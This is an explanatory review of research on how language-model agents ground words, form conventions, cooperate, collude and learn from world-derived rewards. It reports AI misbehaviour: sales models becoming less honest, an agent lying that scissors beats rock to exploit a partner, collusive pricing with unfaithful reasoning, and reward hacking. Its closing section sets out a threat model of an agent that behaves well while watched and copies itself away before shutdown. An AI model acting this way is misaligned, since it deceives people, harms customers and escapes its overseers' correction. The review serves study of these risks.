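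People stop checking whether they understand each other once they understand well enough for their purpose. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts air traffic control, which may require perfect accuracy, with strangers chatting in a checkout line, who need only be polite.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often language models try to establish shared understanding. They took conversations in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations, and had GPT-3.5 write that person's next turn from the same history. On average, its turns were 77.5% less likely than the human turns to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or a simple acknowledgement. In the emotional support conversations, human supporters asked follow-up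 questions in 28% of their turns and clarifying questions in 3%, while GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11% and never asked for clarification. In the English lessons, however, it asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did.

Shaikh and colleagues attribute part of the gap to training on human preferences. This is plausible because a rater who sees a single reply may prefer one that gives an answer over one that asks a question. But their results for Mistral, an open model, are mixed. This training reduced follow-up questions from 20% to 16% of turns and raised acknowledgements from 12% to 19%. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised its follow-up rate to 42%, well above the human rate, so getting a model to ask questions is easier than getting it to ask them at the right time.

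*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes real conversations with chatbots. Users asked for or gave clarification in 6% of their turns, while the models did so in 2%. Users asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for people playing the part of an assistant.

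The chatbots' 2% was not unusually low, since people playing assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns. But chatbot users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% for people with a human assistant. The chance that a turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% overall, but rose to 30% if the previous turn had also dealt with one. The tasks differed between the two settings, and the chatbots were older models, so these figures are a poor guide to how often current assistants ask for clarification.

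More recent work suggests that asking more questions alone wouldn't solve the problem. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models that take images and text are overconfident, and that their requests for clarification don't match their uncertainty. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answer a clarifying question may feel that the assistant has understood them and check its answer less carefully, even if it is wrong.

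### Describing the same thing twice

When people refer to the same odd object repeatedly, their descriptions get shorter. One pair in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues settled on "scary rodent" for a basket. Psychologists call this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners. Researchers study these pacts with reference games, in which one player describes a picture and the other has to pick it out.

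In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), partners took turns describing ten tangrams, which are figures made of simple geometric shapes. Each tangram came up once in each of five blocks, and after every turn both partners learned which one was correct. The AI player was GPT-5.

| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, first block | Words per description, last block |
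| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |

The two copies of GPT-5 became more accurate than people but kept writing long descriptions. People mostly used comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 listed triangles and angles. Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use short comparisons and to shorten them as the game went on. Its messages to people became as short as human ones, and its human partners could no longer reliably tell that it was an AI. But these mixed pairs were still much less accurate than pairs of people. One possible reason is that GPT-5 and a person see different things in the same figure, so a short label that makes sense to one doesn't help the other.

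Zeng and colleagues used photographs of baskets and let the partners chat freely. Over four rounds, the accuracy of human pairs rose from 80% to over 90%, while that of GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92% to 77%. Accuracy fell fastest when GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person. The model sometimes described them in the wrong order or added details to a description that had already worked.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no sign of building common ground. But their main experiment ran the model without step-by-step reasoning, to keep its replies fast. With reasoning switched on, accuracy in the last round was between 92% and 100%, though the descriptions were still long. They ran each setting with reasoning only once or twice, but the results suggest that the falling accuracy came at least partly from the lack of reasoning.

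Two copies of a model may also use the same words without having agreed on them, because they learned from the same text. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested this by comparing real pairs with artificial ones, which combined a round from one pair with a round from another pair describing the same tangram at about the same point in the game. If partners had developed their own labels, real pairs should share more words than artificial ones. Human pairs did, and the difference grew during the game. GPT-5 pairs showed no detectable difference, so their shared wording needn't have come from a shared history. The test measured only wording, and GPT-5 may still have used the history in Jones and colleagues' game to learn which figure a description meant.

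Models can learn to form shorter labels if training penalizes extra words. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had one model write four descriptions of a picture and another model guess the picture from each description. They trained the first model to prefer the shortest description that led to a correct guess. For example, if descriptions of 12, 7 and 4 words worked and one of 2 words failed, they trained the model to prefer the 4-word description.

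The trained model then played with new human partners. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and its partners' success rose by about 15%. By the fourth time a photograph came up, people responded 52% faster. A version trained only for success wrote messages that grew 7% longer, and one trained only for brevity communicated less well. The model's parameters stayed fixed during these games, so it had learned a general way of adapting to a partner, which carried over from model partners to human ones. The experiment doesn't show that the words became more deeply connected to the pictures.

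### How a convention spreads

The naming game is a simple model of how a whole group could settle on a word. In the standard version, which *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes, every player starts with an empty list of names. Suppose four players need a word for an object:

1. Ana meets Ben and invents "lume". Ben doesn't know it, so he adds it to his list.
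2. Cleo meets Dev and invents "tob", which Dev adds to his.
3. Ben meets Cleo and says "lume". Cleo adds it and now has two names.
4. Ana meets Cleo and says "lume". Cleo knows it this time, so both of them keep "lume" and delete everything else.

Only Dev still uses "tob", and he will probably drop it after a few more meetings. Each match removes competing names, so a name with a small lead tends to take over. Nobody has to see the whole group or want it to agree. In a group where anyone can meet anyone, the number of meetings needed to reach agreement grows roughly as N^(3/2) for N players, according to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), so four times as many players need about eight times as many meetings.

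Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, later published in *Science Advances*, gave a version of this game to groups of language models. In each game, two agents chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing each other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five games, but the prompt didn't mention the group. With each of the four models tested, groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing among all 26 letters.

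Groups settled on some letters much more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. With no history, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. By their third game they chose it 56.3% of the time, and groups went on to favour it strongly. The preference came from agents treating the two letters differently after failing with both. They went back to M 85% of the time after failing with M and then Q, but went back to Q only 45% of the time after failing with Q and then M.

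Each agent has a bias that appears only once it has some history, though the result is often summarised less precisely as a group bias that no individual has. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would miss this bias, but giving the agent a range of invented histories might reveal it.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always chose the losing letter, to see how many it would take to change an established convention. In experiments with people, about 25% of a group was enough. With Llama 3, 2% could overturn the weaker letter, or one agent in a group of 48. With Llama 2, overturning the stronger letter took 67%. Some groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents added.

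In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may be repeating what they have read. When asked about a description of the game, most of the models they tested identified it as a coordination game and answered that players should repeat a choice that works. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that, as far as each model could tell, it had a single opponent. If every agent had stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the group would never have agreed. A memorised strategy also wouldn't explain why a minority could change the outcome. The reply is convincing about the group results, although what the models have read may well explain why each agent repeats a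 choice that worked.

Later results vary so much between models that there is no general tipping point. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that some models switched to the new name when 20% of the agents were committed to it, and others needed 30% or more. In two models no minority overturned the convention, and in two others no convention formed. The models that did agree did so 2 to 28 times faster than the simple mathematical version of the game. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in groups that mix different models, the strongest model's convention takes over.

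These groups have a convention, but it isn't about anything. In Lewis's game the red light carries information about dirty mugs because it correlates with them, whereas the letter M correlates only with other agents' use of M. The experiments therefore show how agents can come to agree on a word, but they aren't evidence that agreement makes a word refer to anything.

### When the words drift

Agents can also agree on a use of words that nobody else shares. Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela demonstrated this language drift in 2019 with two translation models, one that translated French into English and another that translated that English into German. After training each model on human translations, the researchers trained the two together, rewarding only the quality of the final German. The German improved while the English got worse.

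For example, the first model might start translating the French word for "bowl" as "mug", and the second might learn to translate "mug" as the German word for "bowl". The German would then be correct and the reward would stay high. A penalty for unlikely English doesn't prevent this, because "she filled the mug with soup" is a fluent sentence. Lee and colleagues therefore also required the English to match a photograph of the scene. Because the models couldn't change the photographs, this requirement helped keep "mug" referring to mugs. Combining the fluency penalty with the photographs worked best.

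Large models now show a milder change in how they write. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied nine recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All nine used rare word combinations more often than people do, and more often gave inanimate subjects verbs that normally need a living one, as when a conversation "is eating its own tail". The models also tended to use nouns as verbs ("calendar it") more often than paraphrases of the same sentences did. The paraphrases were made by translating the text into Japanese and back, which makes most writing plainer, so the comparison with human writing is the better evidence.

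Clark and colleagues suggest that training for mathematics and code rewards short, correct answers, whether or not a person can follow them. To test this, they trained a model on a task that penalized length. The model learned to choose shorter constructions even where people wouldn't, and it did the same with constructions that weren't part of the training. The trend isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on nearly all the measures.

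Vaduguru and colleagues also rewarded brevity, yet people understood their model faster, probably because of the listener used in training. That listener was another model that had learned from human text and didn't change during training, so a private code would have failed. Lee and colleagues' second translator kept learning, so it could adapt to whatever the first one wrote.

### Learning a word from a correction

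A teacher can prevent drift by objecting to a misused word. The BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters, added a track in 2025 for models that learn by interacting with a teacher model. Such a teacher can correct a student's wording, but in a text-only conversation it can't show the student the object a word refers to.

*Processing Embodied Conversation for Interactive Task Learning* (Rubavičius, 2025), a University of Edinburgh thesis, studies teachers who can point. For example, a person tells a robot to put "the two granny smiths" in a basket. The robot can see the apples but has never come across the name, and even a vision system designed to find arbitrary objects failed to pick out granny smiths. The robot can ask a question, or try something and see whether the teacher objects.

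The method gets more out of each reply by working out what follows from it. Suppose there are five apples. "The two granny smiths" implies that exactly two of them are granny smiths, which leaves ten possible pairs. The robot has several ways to narrow these down:

- It can point at one apple and ask, "Is this a granny smith?" A yes leaves four possible pairs and a no leaves six.
- It can say, "Show me the two granny smiths." This takes the teacher more effort but leaves only one pair, and it gives the robot two examples of granny smiths and three of other apples.
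- It can pick up an apple and risk being wrong. If the teacher says, "No, this is a golden delicious," six pairs remain. The robot has also learned a second name, and can infer from the "no" that a golden delicious isn't a granny smith.

The robot has to learn when a question is worth the teacher's effort. In Rubavičius's experiments, agents that drew these logical inferences learned to do their tasks better than agents that didn't. This improves sensorimotor grounding, because the robot learns to recognise the apples the new word names.

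The robot's success also depends on three generous assumptions: the system translates every sentence into logic without error, no object hides another, and the teacher is always right. A real teacher might overlook a third granny smith at the back of the table and point to the other two as "all the granny smiths". The robot would then wrongly conclude that the third apple was not a granny smith, and would learn to distinguish it from the other two.

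## What agents teach each other about conduct

A model's partner can object to being cheated as well as to a misused word, so interacting with others might also teach the model how to behave. The zero-sum games used for self-play can't test this, because the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. In most interactions both sides can gain, and one side can often gain more by cheating. When researchers have trained models on games of this kind, the results have depended heavily on whose gains the reward counts.

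### The prisoner's dilemma

In the best-known such game, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. Each cell gives Ana's points first and Ben's second:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ana's reward is her own points. If Ben cooperates, she gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She does better by defecting no matter what he does. The same is true for Ben, so they both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

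Now suppose her reward is the sum of their points. If Ben cooperates, the sum is 6 when she cooperates and 5 when she defects. If he defects, the sum is 5 when she cooperates and 2 when she defects. She should therefore cooperate whatever he does, even if he always defects and she never scores a point.

Repeating the game lets players respond to each other. A strategy called tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against it, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points and one who always defects earns 5 + 9 = 14. Even a selfish player should therefore cooperate with tit-for-tat, at least until the last round.

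### Rewarding a model for cooperating

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on the repeated game, with 4 points instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. The prompt listed the payoffs and the previous moves but called the options "action1" and "action2" and never named the game. The model learned by PPO, playing against tit-for-tat or against another model in training. Tennant and colleagues compared four main rewards:

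- the model's own points;
- the sum of both players' points;
- a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and otherwise nothing;
- the model's own points minus that penalty.

With the first reward, the model learned to defect, even against tit-for-tat, where defecting loses points in the long run. The training probably credited each move only with the points from that round. With the joint reward, it learned to cooperate. With the penalty alone, it almost entirely stopped defecting against cooperators and also came to cooperate in general, which the penalty didn't require. With the fourth reward, it cooperated about half the time but still followed the rule against defecting against cooperators. Models trained first on their own points and then on a moral reward partly unlearned their selfishness.

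Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with the actions renamed "action3" and "action4". The rule against betraying a cooperator carried over well, the joint reward less so. In one of the games, each player gets 4 points if both defect and 1 if both cooperate, so a model maximizing the total would defect, but the model trained on the total kept cooperating.

It had apparently learned to prefer the cooperative option rather than to work out which option gives the highest total. Even that preference was partly tied to the symbols used for the actions. When "action2" was changed to mean cooperating instead of defecting, the selfish model kept choosing it and looked highly moral, while the others looked worse. GLAM's agent similarly depended on the exact wording of its commands.

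*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove that the moral lesson generalises. Some of Tennant and colleagues' results support the objection. When the models had to choose between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to do it alone, with no points mentioned, their choices were closer to random, though they still leaned in the direction of their training.

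Even in larger models, learning to cooperate in a game evidently doesn't reliably improve moral judgement. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 with a similar combination of game points and moral rewards. The model's choices in 30 short stories about matters such as corruption and loyalty improved slightly, from 0.048 to 0.035 on a scale where 0 is best. But its accuracy on 200 questions from ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, fell from 78% to 66.5%. A 9-billion-parameter version answered the questions slightly better but made slightly worse choices in the stories.

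### Cheats, victims and reciprocators

A model that always cooperates is also easy to exploit. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a game where two agents divide ten coins. Each agent has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents exchange messages, then each requests a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.

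The agents score highest together when they are honest about their hands and give every coin to the agent who values it more. This earns 100 points a round, an average of 50 per agent, since each wins the hand equally often. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on this game in three ways. These are the average points per round:

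| Training | With its own kind | Against selfish agents | What the selfish agents got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own points (selfish) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Selfish agents, trained on their own points, told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy when trained this way, although some had started out fairly cooperative. Agents trained on joint points did almost perfectly with each other, but when paired with a selfish agent, they got only about a third as much as it did.

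The reciprocal method, called Advantage Alignment, makes an agent's kindness depend on how well things have been going. Let A1(t) be how much better than expected the agent's move at time t turned out for itself, and A2(t) how much better it turned out for its partner. Training then uses

A1(t) + βγ · A2(t) · Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A1(k),

where γ is the discount and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum measures how well the agent has done recently. Set β and γ to 1 for simplicity, and take a move that costs the agent 1 and gives its partner 2. If the recent sum is 1, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, so training encourages the move. If the partner has been cheating and the sum is −1, the total is −1 − 2 = −3, and training discourages it.

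The method isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs still ended in greedy behavior, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, failed. Training also requires data on how well each move turned out for the partner, which a company would rarely have about a competitor's agent.

An agent's conduct also depends on the partners it trains with. When Piche and colleagues trained an agent against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, it began to exploit the larger model after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS accepted this. The same selfish training against a fixed reciprocal agent taught the learner to cooperate, because it gained nothing by cheating. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) likewise reports that agents can influence how others learn, making them exploitable in some games and cooperative in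 others.

### Learning manners from a simulated public

Language models can't learn how to talk to people from points in a game. Earlier work tried to teach this using feedback from simulated neighbours. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built three societies of 100 language-model agents on a ten-by-ten grid. An agent answered a sensitive question from a pool of 9,662, nearby agents rated the answer and explained their ratings, and the first agent revised its answer.

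This produced 169,000 training examples for a small model. It first learned to prefer highly rated answers, more strongly when the ratings differed more. It then learned to write feedback like the neighbours', and finally to use such feedback to repair a bad answer. Liu and colleagues report better results than existing methods on six tests of social and moral behaviour. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) describes later versions with longer conversations, moral discussions and political debates.

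The simulated neighbours were OpenAI models, so their norms of conduct came from their own training. The method is an inexpensive way to pass those norms to a smaller model, but it is weak evidence that a society of models can discover its own. Like the human raters they replaced, the neighbours judged answers without seeing any consequences.

That weakness matters more when the audience is choosing what to buy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers chose between two versions of each text, and the models learned to imitate the winners. In a test with Llama's sales pitches, human readers also preferred the trained model's version, in 520 of 925 cases.

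The trained models also became somewhat less honest. El and Zou had GPT-4o check the texts for five kinds of harmful content, such as false claims about a product. Across two models and two training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the worst case, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. But the increases were often tiny. For example, a 14% rise in misleading sales pitches from Llama amounts to about three more in every thousand. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to as low as 5.5%.

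Nobody rewarded the models for lying, but the simulated customers saw only the pitch, not the product, so a false claim could win as easily as a true one. This result is more worrying than it looks from the small numbers, because companies have an obvious reason to train models on what sells.

### Sharing a lake

Larger groups face a version of the same dilemma whenever they share something that can run out. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of such situations. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake. The lake might hold at most 100 tonnes of fish, for example, and the fish left after each monthly catch double, up to that limit (*Theory of Scene*, 2026). If less than 5 tonnes remain, the stock collapses. The simulation lasts at most 12 months.

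Five agents can take 10 tonnes each a month forever, because the 50 tonnes left in the lake double to 100. If one agent takes 20 while the others take 10, the stock falls from 100 to 40 and recovers only to 80. The next month it falls to 20 and recovers to 40, less than the 60 the agents want in the third month. The greedy agent therefore catches at most 80 tonnes in total, compared with the 120 it would have caught over the year if everyone had kept to 10 a month. An agent that can look a few months ahead thus has a selfish reason not to overfish.

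Most of the models in the original experiments did not plan that far ahead. The best of the 15 had a survival rate of only 54%. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences and notes that agents did better in related games when they explicitly considered the future. A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original results.

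The newest work suggests that poor reasoning isn't the only reason agents fail to cooperate, since better models haven't entirely fixed the problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes groups of agents that overuse a shared energy supply to their own disadvantage. It also cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they gave up nothing by doing so. The paper therefore recommends describing the whole situation in any test instead of treating cooperation as a fixed trait of a model.

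Institutions may help agents cooperate. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) argues that an elected leader can improve how a group of agents manages a shared resource. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents discuss rules for a fishery, write them as short programs and vote on them. The rules can fine an agent for taking too much, move fish from one agent to another or expel a member. In the hardest setting, where the lake can't feed all five, the agents readily drafted rules that would save the group by removing members, but almost never passed them.

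This may not be bad conduct. Letting everyone starve is a poor outcome, but many people would also hesitate to vote a neighbour off the lake, and a developer might prefer agents that hesitate. Whether the stock survives is a measure of how well a group manages a resource, which is only part of behaving well.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, agents have partly different goals and end up with an outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, usually at someone else's expense.

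Hammond and colleagues measured miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5. They trained one on American rules for making way for an ambulance, which say to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which say to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 failures for models without this training. Both drivers had the goal of letting the ambulance through, and each followed a sound convention, but the two conventions conflicted.

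In the coin game, two selfish agents earned 27.5 points each when both could have earned nearly 50, and neither could have raised its score by becoming generous on its own.

Collusion is cooperation that harms a third party. Suppose two shops sell identical mugs, which cost them £4 each, to 100 customers who always buy the cheaper one. If both charge £10, each sells 50 and makes £300. If one cuts its price to £9, it sells all 100 and makes £500, while the other makes nothing. If both charge £9, each makes £250. These profits are ordered like the points in the prisoner's dilemma, but here the customers are better off when the shops defect. An agent trained on the shops' joint profit would learn to keep prices high. The joint reward that looked like a moral improvement in the coin game produces a cartel here because it leaves out the customers.

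Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, had nine language models set prices in simulated markets with two or three sellers, and found prices above the competitive level. They also checked whether the models' written reasoning would reveal the collusion. The most collusive model openly said it intended to cooperate, but its reasoning did not match how it set its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour also kept prices too high in both kinds of market. Lee and Park conclude that reading a model's reasoning isn't enough by itself to prevent collusion.

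*Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which simulated firms run by language models divided a market by specialising in different goods, without communicating. But the sellers in such simulations are usually identical or nearly so. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when sellers differ, for example when one cares less about future profits and is more tempted to undercut the others. Real markets, where sellers differ more, should therefore be less prone to collusion than simulated ones, unless many firms rely on the same few models.

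### What has happened outside the laboratory

The best evidence of collusion in a real market involves pricing algorithms simpler than language models. German petrol stations began to adopt these algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report a study that found they raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with some competition. The algorithms adjusted prices using data such as the weather and competitors' prices.

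Language models have also started to set prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that Delta Air Lines uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. This does not show that the technology colludes.

Piche and colleagues describe a deployed case that is closer to conflict. Crawlers collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some of the sites went down. The web servers were a shared resource, like the fish in the lake. Each crawler's owner wanted the code, but together the crawlers made it unavailable to everyone. This didn't require bad intentions, and probably didn't require the crawlers to detect each other.

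### Why testing one model is not enough

Developers normally test a model by itself, but some failures appear only when agents interact. The American and Indian drivers would each have passed a test in their own country. Similarly, a catch of 14 tonnes is harmless if the other four agents take 9 each but ruinous if they also take 14, so a developer can't tell from one agent's catch whether the lake will survive.

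A test with a partner is useful only if the partner is well chosen. With a cooperative partner, an agent that always cooperates behaves identically to one that plays tit-for-tat. They differ only once the partner defects, when the tit-for-tat agent defects in return and the other keeps cooperating at a loss. Some tendencies appear only after agents have interacted for a while, such as the group bias towards one letter in the naming games. Agents might also exchange messages that a human reader wouldn't notice.

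Testing every group is impractical. Ten models can form 2,002 different groups of five if a model can appear more than once, even with the task and instructions fixed. Testing is harder still when a partner keeps learning, because GPT-OSS might have passed a fairness test the day before another agent learned to cheat it.

Making each agent loyal to its own user doesn't remove the problem either. Hammond and colleagues point out that users have conflicting interests, so even perfectly obedient agents can conflict on their behalf. The two shops' agents would be doing exactly what their owners wanted. Tests of single models are still worth running, since an agent that lies to every partner will also lie in a group. But agents also need to be tested in mixed groups, with selfish partners, unfamiliar conventions and people outside the game who stand to lose.

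## Rewards taken from the world, and how they go wrong

The designer of a game decides what its points measure. The two shops' joint profit, for example, didn't count the effect on their customers. Developers must also decide what to measure when they replace people's ratings with rewards taken from the world. David Silver and Richard Sutton want developers to use such rewards far more often, because they think a model that learns from ratings can't do much better than its raters can recognise.

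### The ceiling on human judgement

Suppose a model writes two exercise plans, and an expert gives plan A 8 points out of 10 and plan B 5. When people try them, plan A lowers their resting heart rate by 2 beats a minute and plan B lowers it by 6. Training on the expert's scores makes plans like A more probable, and more training on such scores won't help, because the expert never sees the heart rates. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call such scores "human prejudgement". They argue that these scores limit how good an agent can become, since it can't discover a better strategy that its raters underrate. A grounded reward, computed from the heart rates, would be higher for B even if no expert could explain why B works.

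People can also provide grounded rewards, as long as they report a consequence. In Silver and Sutton's example, someone who eats a cake and finds it tasty is reporting a result, while an expert who approves the recipe is prejudging it.

Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes proofs in a formal language, so that another program can check every step. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This supports their case, but mathematics is unusually favourable to it, because it is very hard to get a false proof past a proof checker, and no comparable check exists for good health. AlphaProof also needed human proofs to get started, much as GLAM's agent needed its language training.

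Silver and Sutton also expect agents to have a continuous stream of experience, whereas the language models of 2025 mostly dealt with short conversations and carried little over from one to the next. Such an agent could follow a user's sleep and exercise for months, and recommend something unpleasant now because it will help later. To do this, the agent has to value the distant future. With the discount of 0.95 from the kitchen example and one step a day, a benefit that arrives after 100 days counts for 0.6% of its full value. With a discount of 0.999, it counts for 90%.

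Besides talking, these agents could operate computers, point a telescope or run a laboratory's robotic arm. They also wouldn't have to think as people do. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for reasoning, and they note that AlphaProof proves theorems quite differently from mathematicians. They add that a model trained to imitate the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People corrected such ideas by testing them, and an agent that can't run its own tests may inherit any mistakes that remain in the human reasoning it imitates.

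This argument is about a model's ability, not about what its words mean. A model trained on old books would learn the same false theories whether or not its word "spirit" referred to anything.

### A reward with two levels

Someone still has to choose what to measure. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that computes a different reward for each user's goal. The reward could depend on exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish, or combine heart rate, sleep and steps if the user wants to get fitter. The user's reports of satisfaction then adjust the network.

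In symbols, let x_t be the measurements at time t, and let θ be the parameters of the network that computes the reward R. At the lower level, the agent learns the policy that earns the most reward:

π_θ = the policy that maximises E[Σ_t γ^t R_θ(x_t)]

At the upper level, the system adjusts the reward so that the resulting policy satisfies the user:

choose θ to maximise E[U | π_θ]

E stands for the expected value and U for the user's satisfaction. The measurements arrive constantly, while the user needs to give an opinion only occasionally. Silver and Sutton therefore hope that a little human data can direct a lot of independent learning.

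For example, the first version of the fitness reward might simply add up the fall in resting heart rate, the hours of sleep and the thousands of steps. The agent compares two plans:

| Plan | Fall in heart rate | Hours of sleep | Thousands of steps | First reward | Adjusted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 2 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 16.8 |
| Punishing | 3 | 5 | 20 | 28 | 15 |

The first reward gives the punishing plan a higher score than the moderate one, but the punishing plan leaves the user exhausted. When the user complains, the upper level doubles the weight on sleep and cuts the weight on steps to a tenth. The moderate plan then scores higher.

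It worked because the user noticed the problem. But user satisfaction, like step count, is a measurement that can differ from what is good for the user. A beta blocker lowers resting heart rate without improving fitness, and a pleased user might never find out. Daily running can slowly damage a knee that feels fine for years.

Silver and Sutton claim three safety benefits for agents that learn this way:

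- **Adaptation.** The agent can adjust to a broken part or a pandemic, and it can notice when its behaviour distresses people and change it.
- **Correctable rewards.** In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paper clips turns the whole Earth into them. Silver and Sutton reply that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that.
- **Slow experiments.** A drug trial takes time even if an AI designed the drug, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

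Silver and Sutton also concede that agents could put people out of work, that people have fewer chances to step in when agents pursue long-term goals on their own, and that agents may be harder to understand if they don't think like people. They add that correcting the reward doesn't guarantee that it ends up right.

The benefit from slow experiments is the weakest, because it doesn't apply to work done entirely on computers. AlphaProof produced its 100 million proofs without any physical experiments, and much of AI research is programming. Adaptation could also help or harm people, because an agent that recognises distress can learn either to stop causing it or to stop people from showing it.

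### Planning around the correction

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents trained mainly on experience could become extremely capable. But he thinks the two-level reward would make them cooperate with people only as long as cooperating benefited them.

Developers now correct an agent by watching what it does and, if they don't like it, switching it off, changing the reward and training it again. For example, an agent in one boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, which a developer could fix by rewarding progress along the course. Byrnes expects this approach to work well for some time. It fails once an agent plans well enough to treat its developers' intervention as another obstacle to plan around, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Such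 an agent might behave well while anyone was watching and copy itself to another computer before anyone tried to switch it off, and by then it would be too late to change the reward.

Byrnes imagines a fitness agent that straps the user's step counter to a paint shaker. Suppose the counter records 100,000 steps while the user sleeps 7 hours and gets no fitter. The adjusted reward gives this plan 24 points and the moderate plan 16.8. If the upper level stops counting steps, the shaker plan's score falls to 14, and the moderate plan again scores higher, at 16. But drugging the user to sleep for 12 hours would then score 24. Byrnes concludes that a clever way of choosing among rewards doesn't help if an agent can game all of them.

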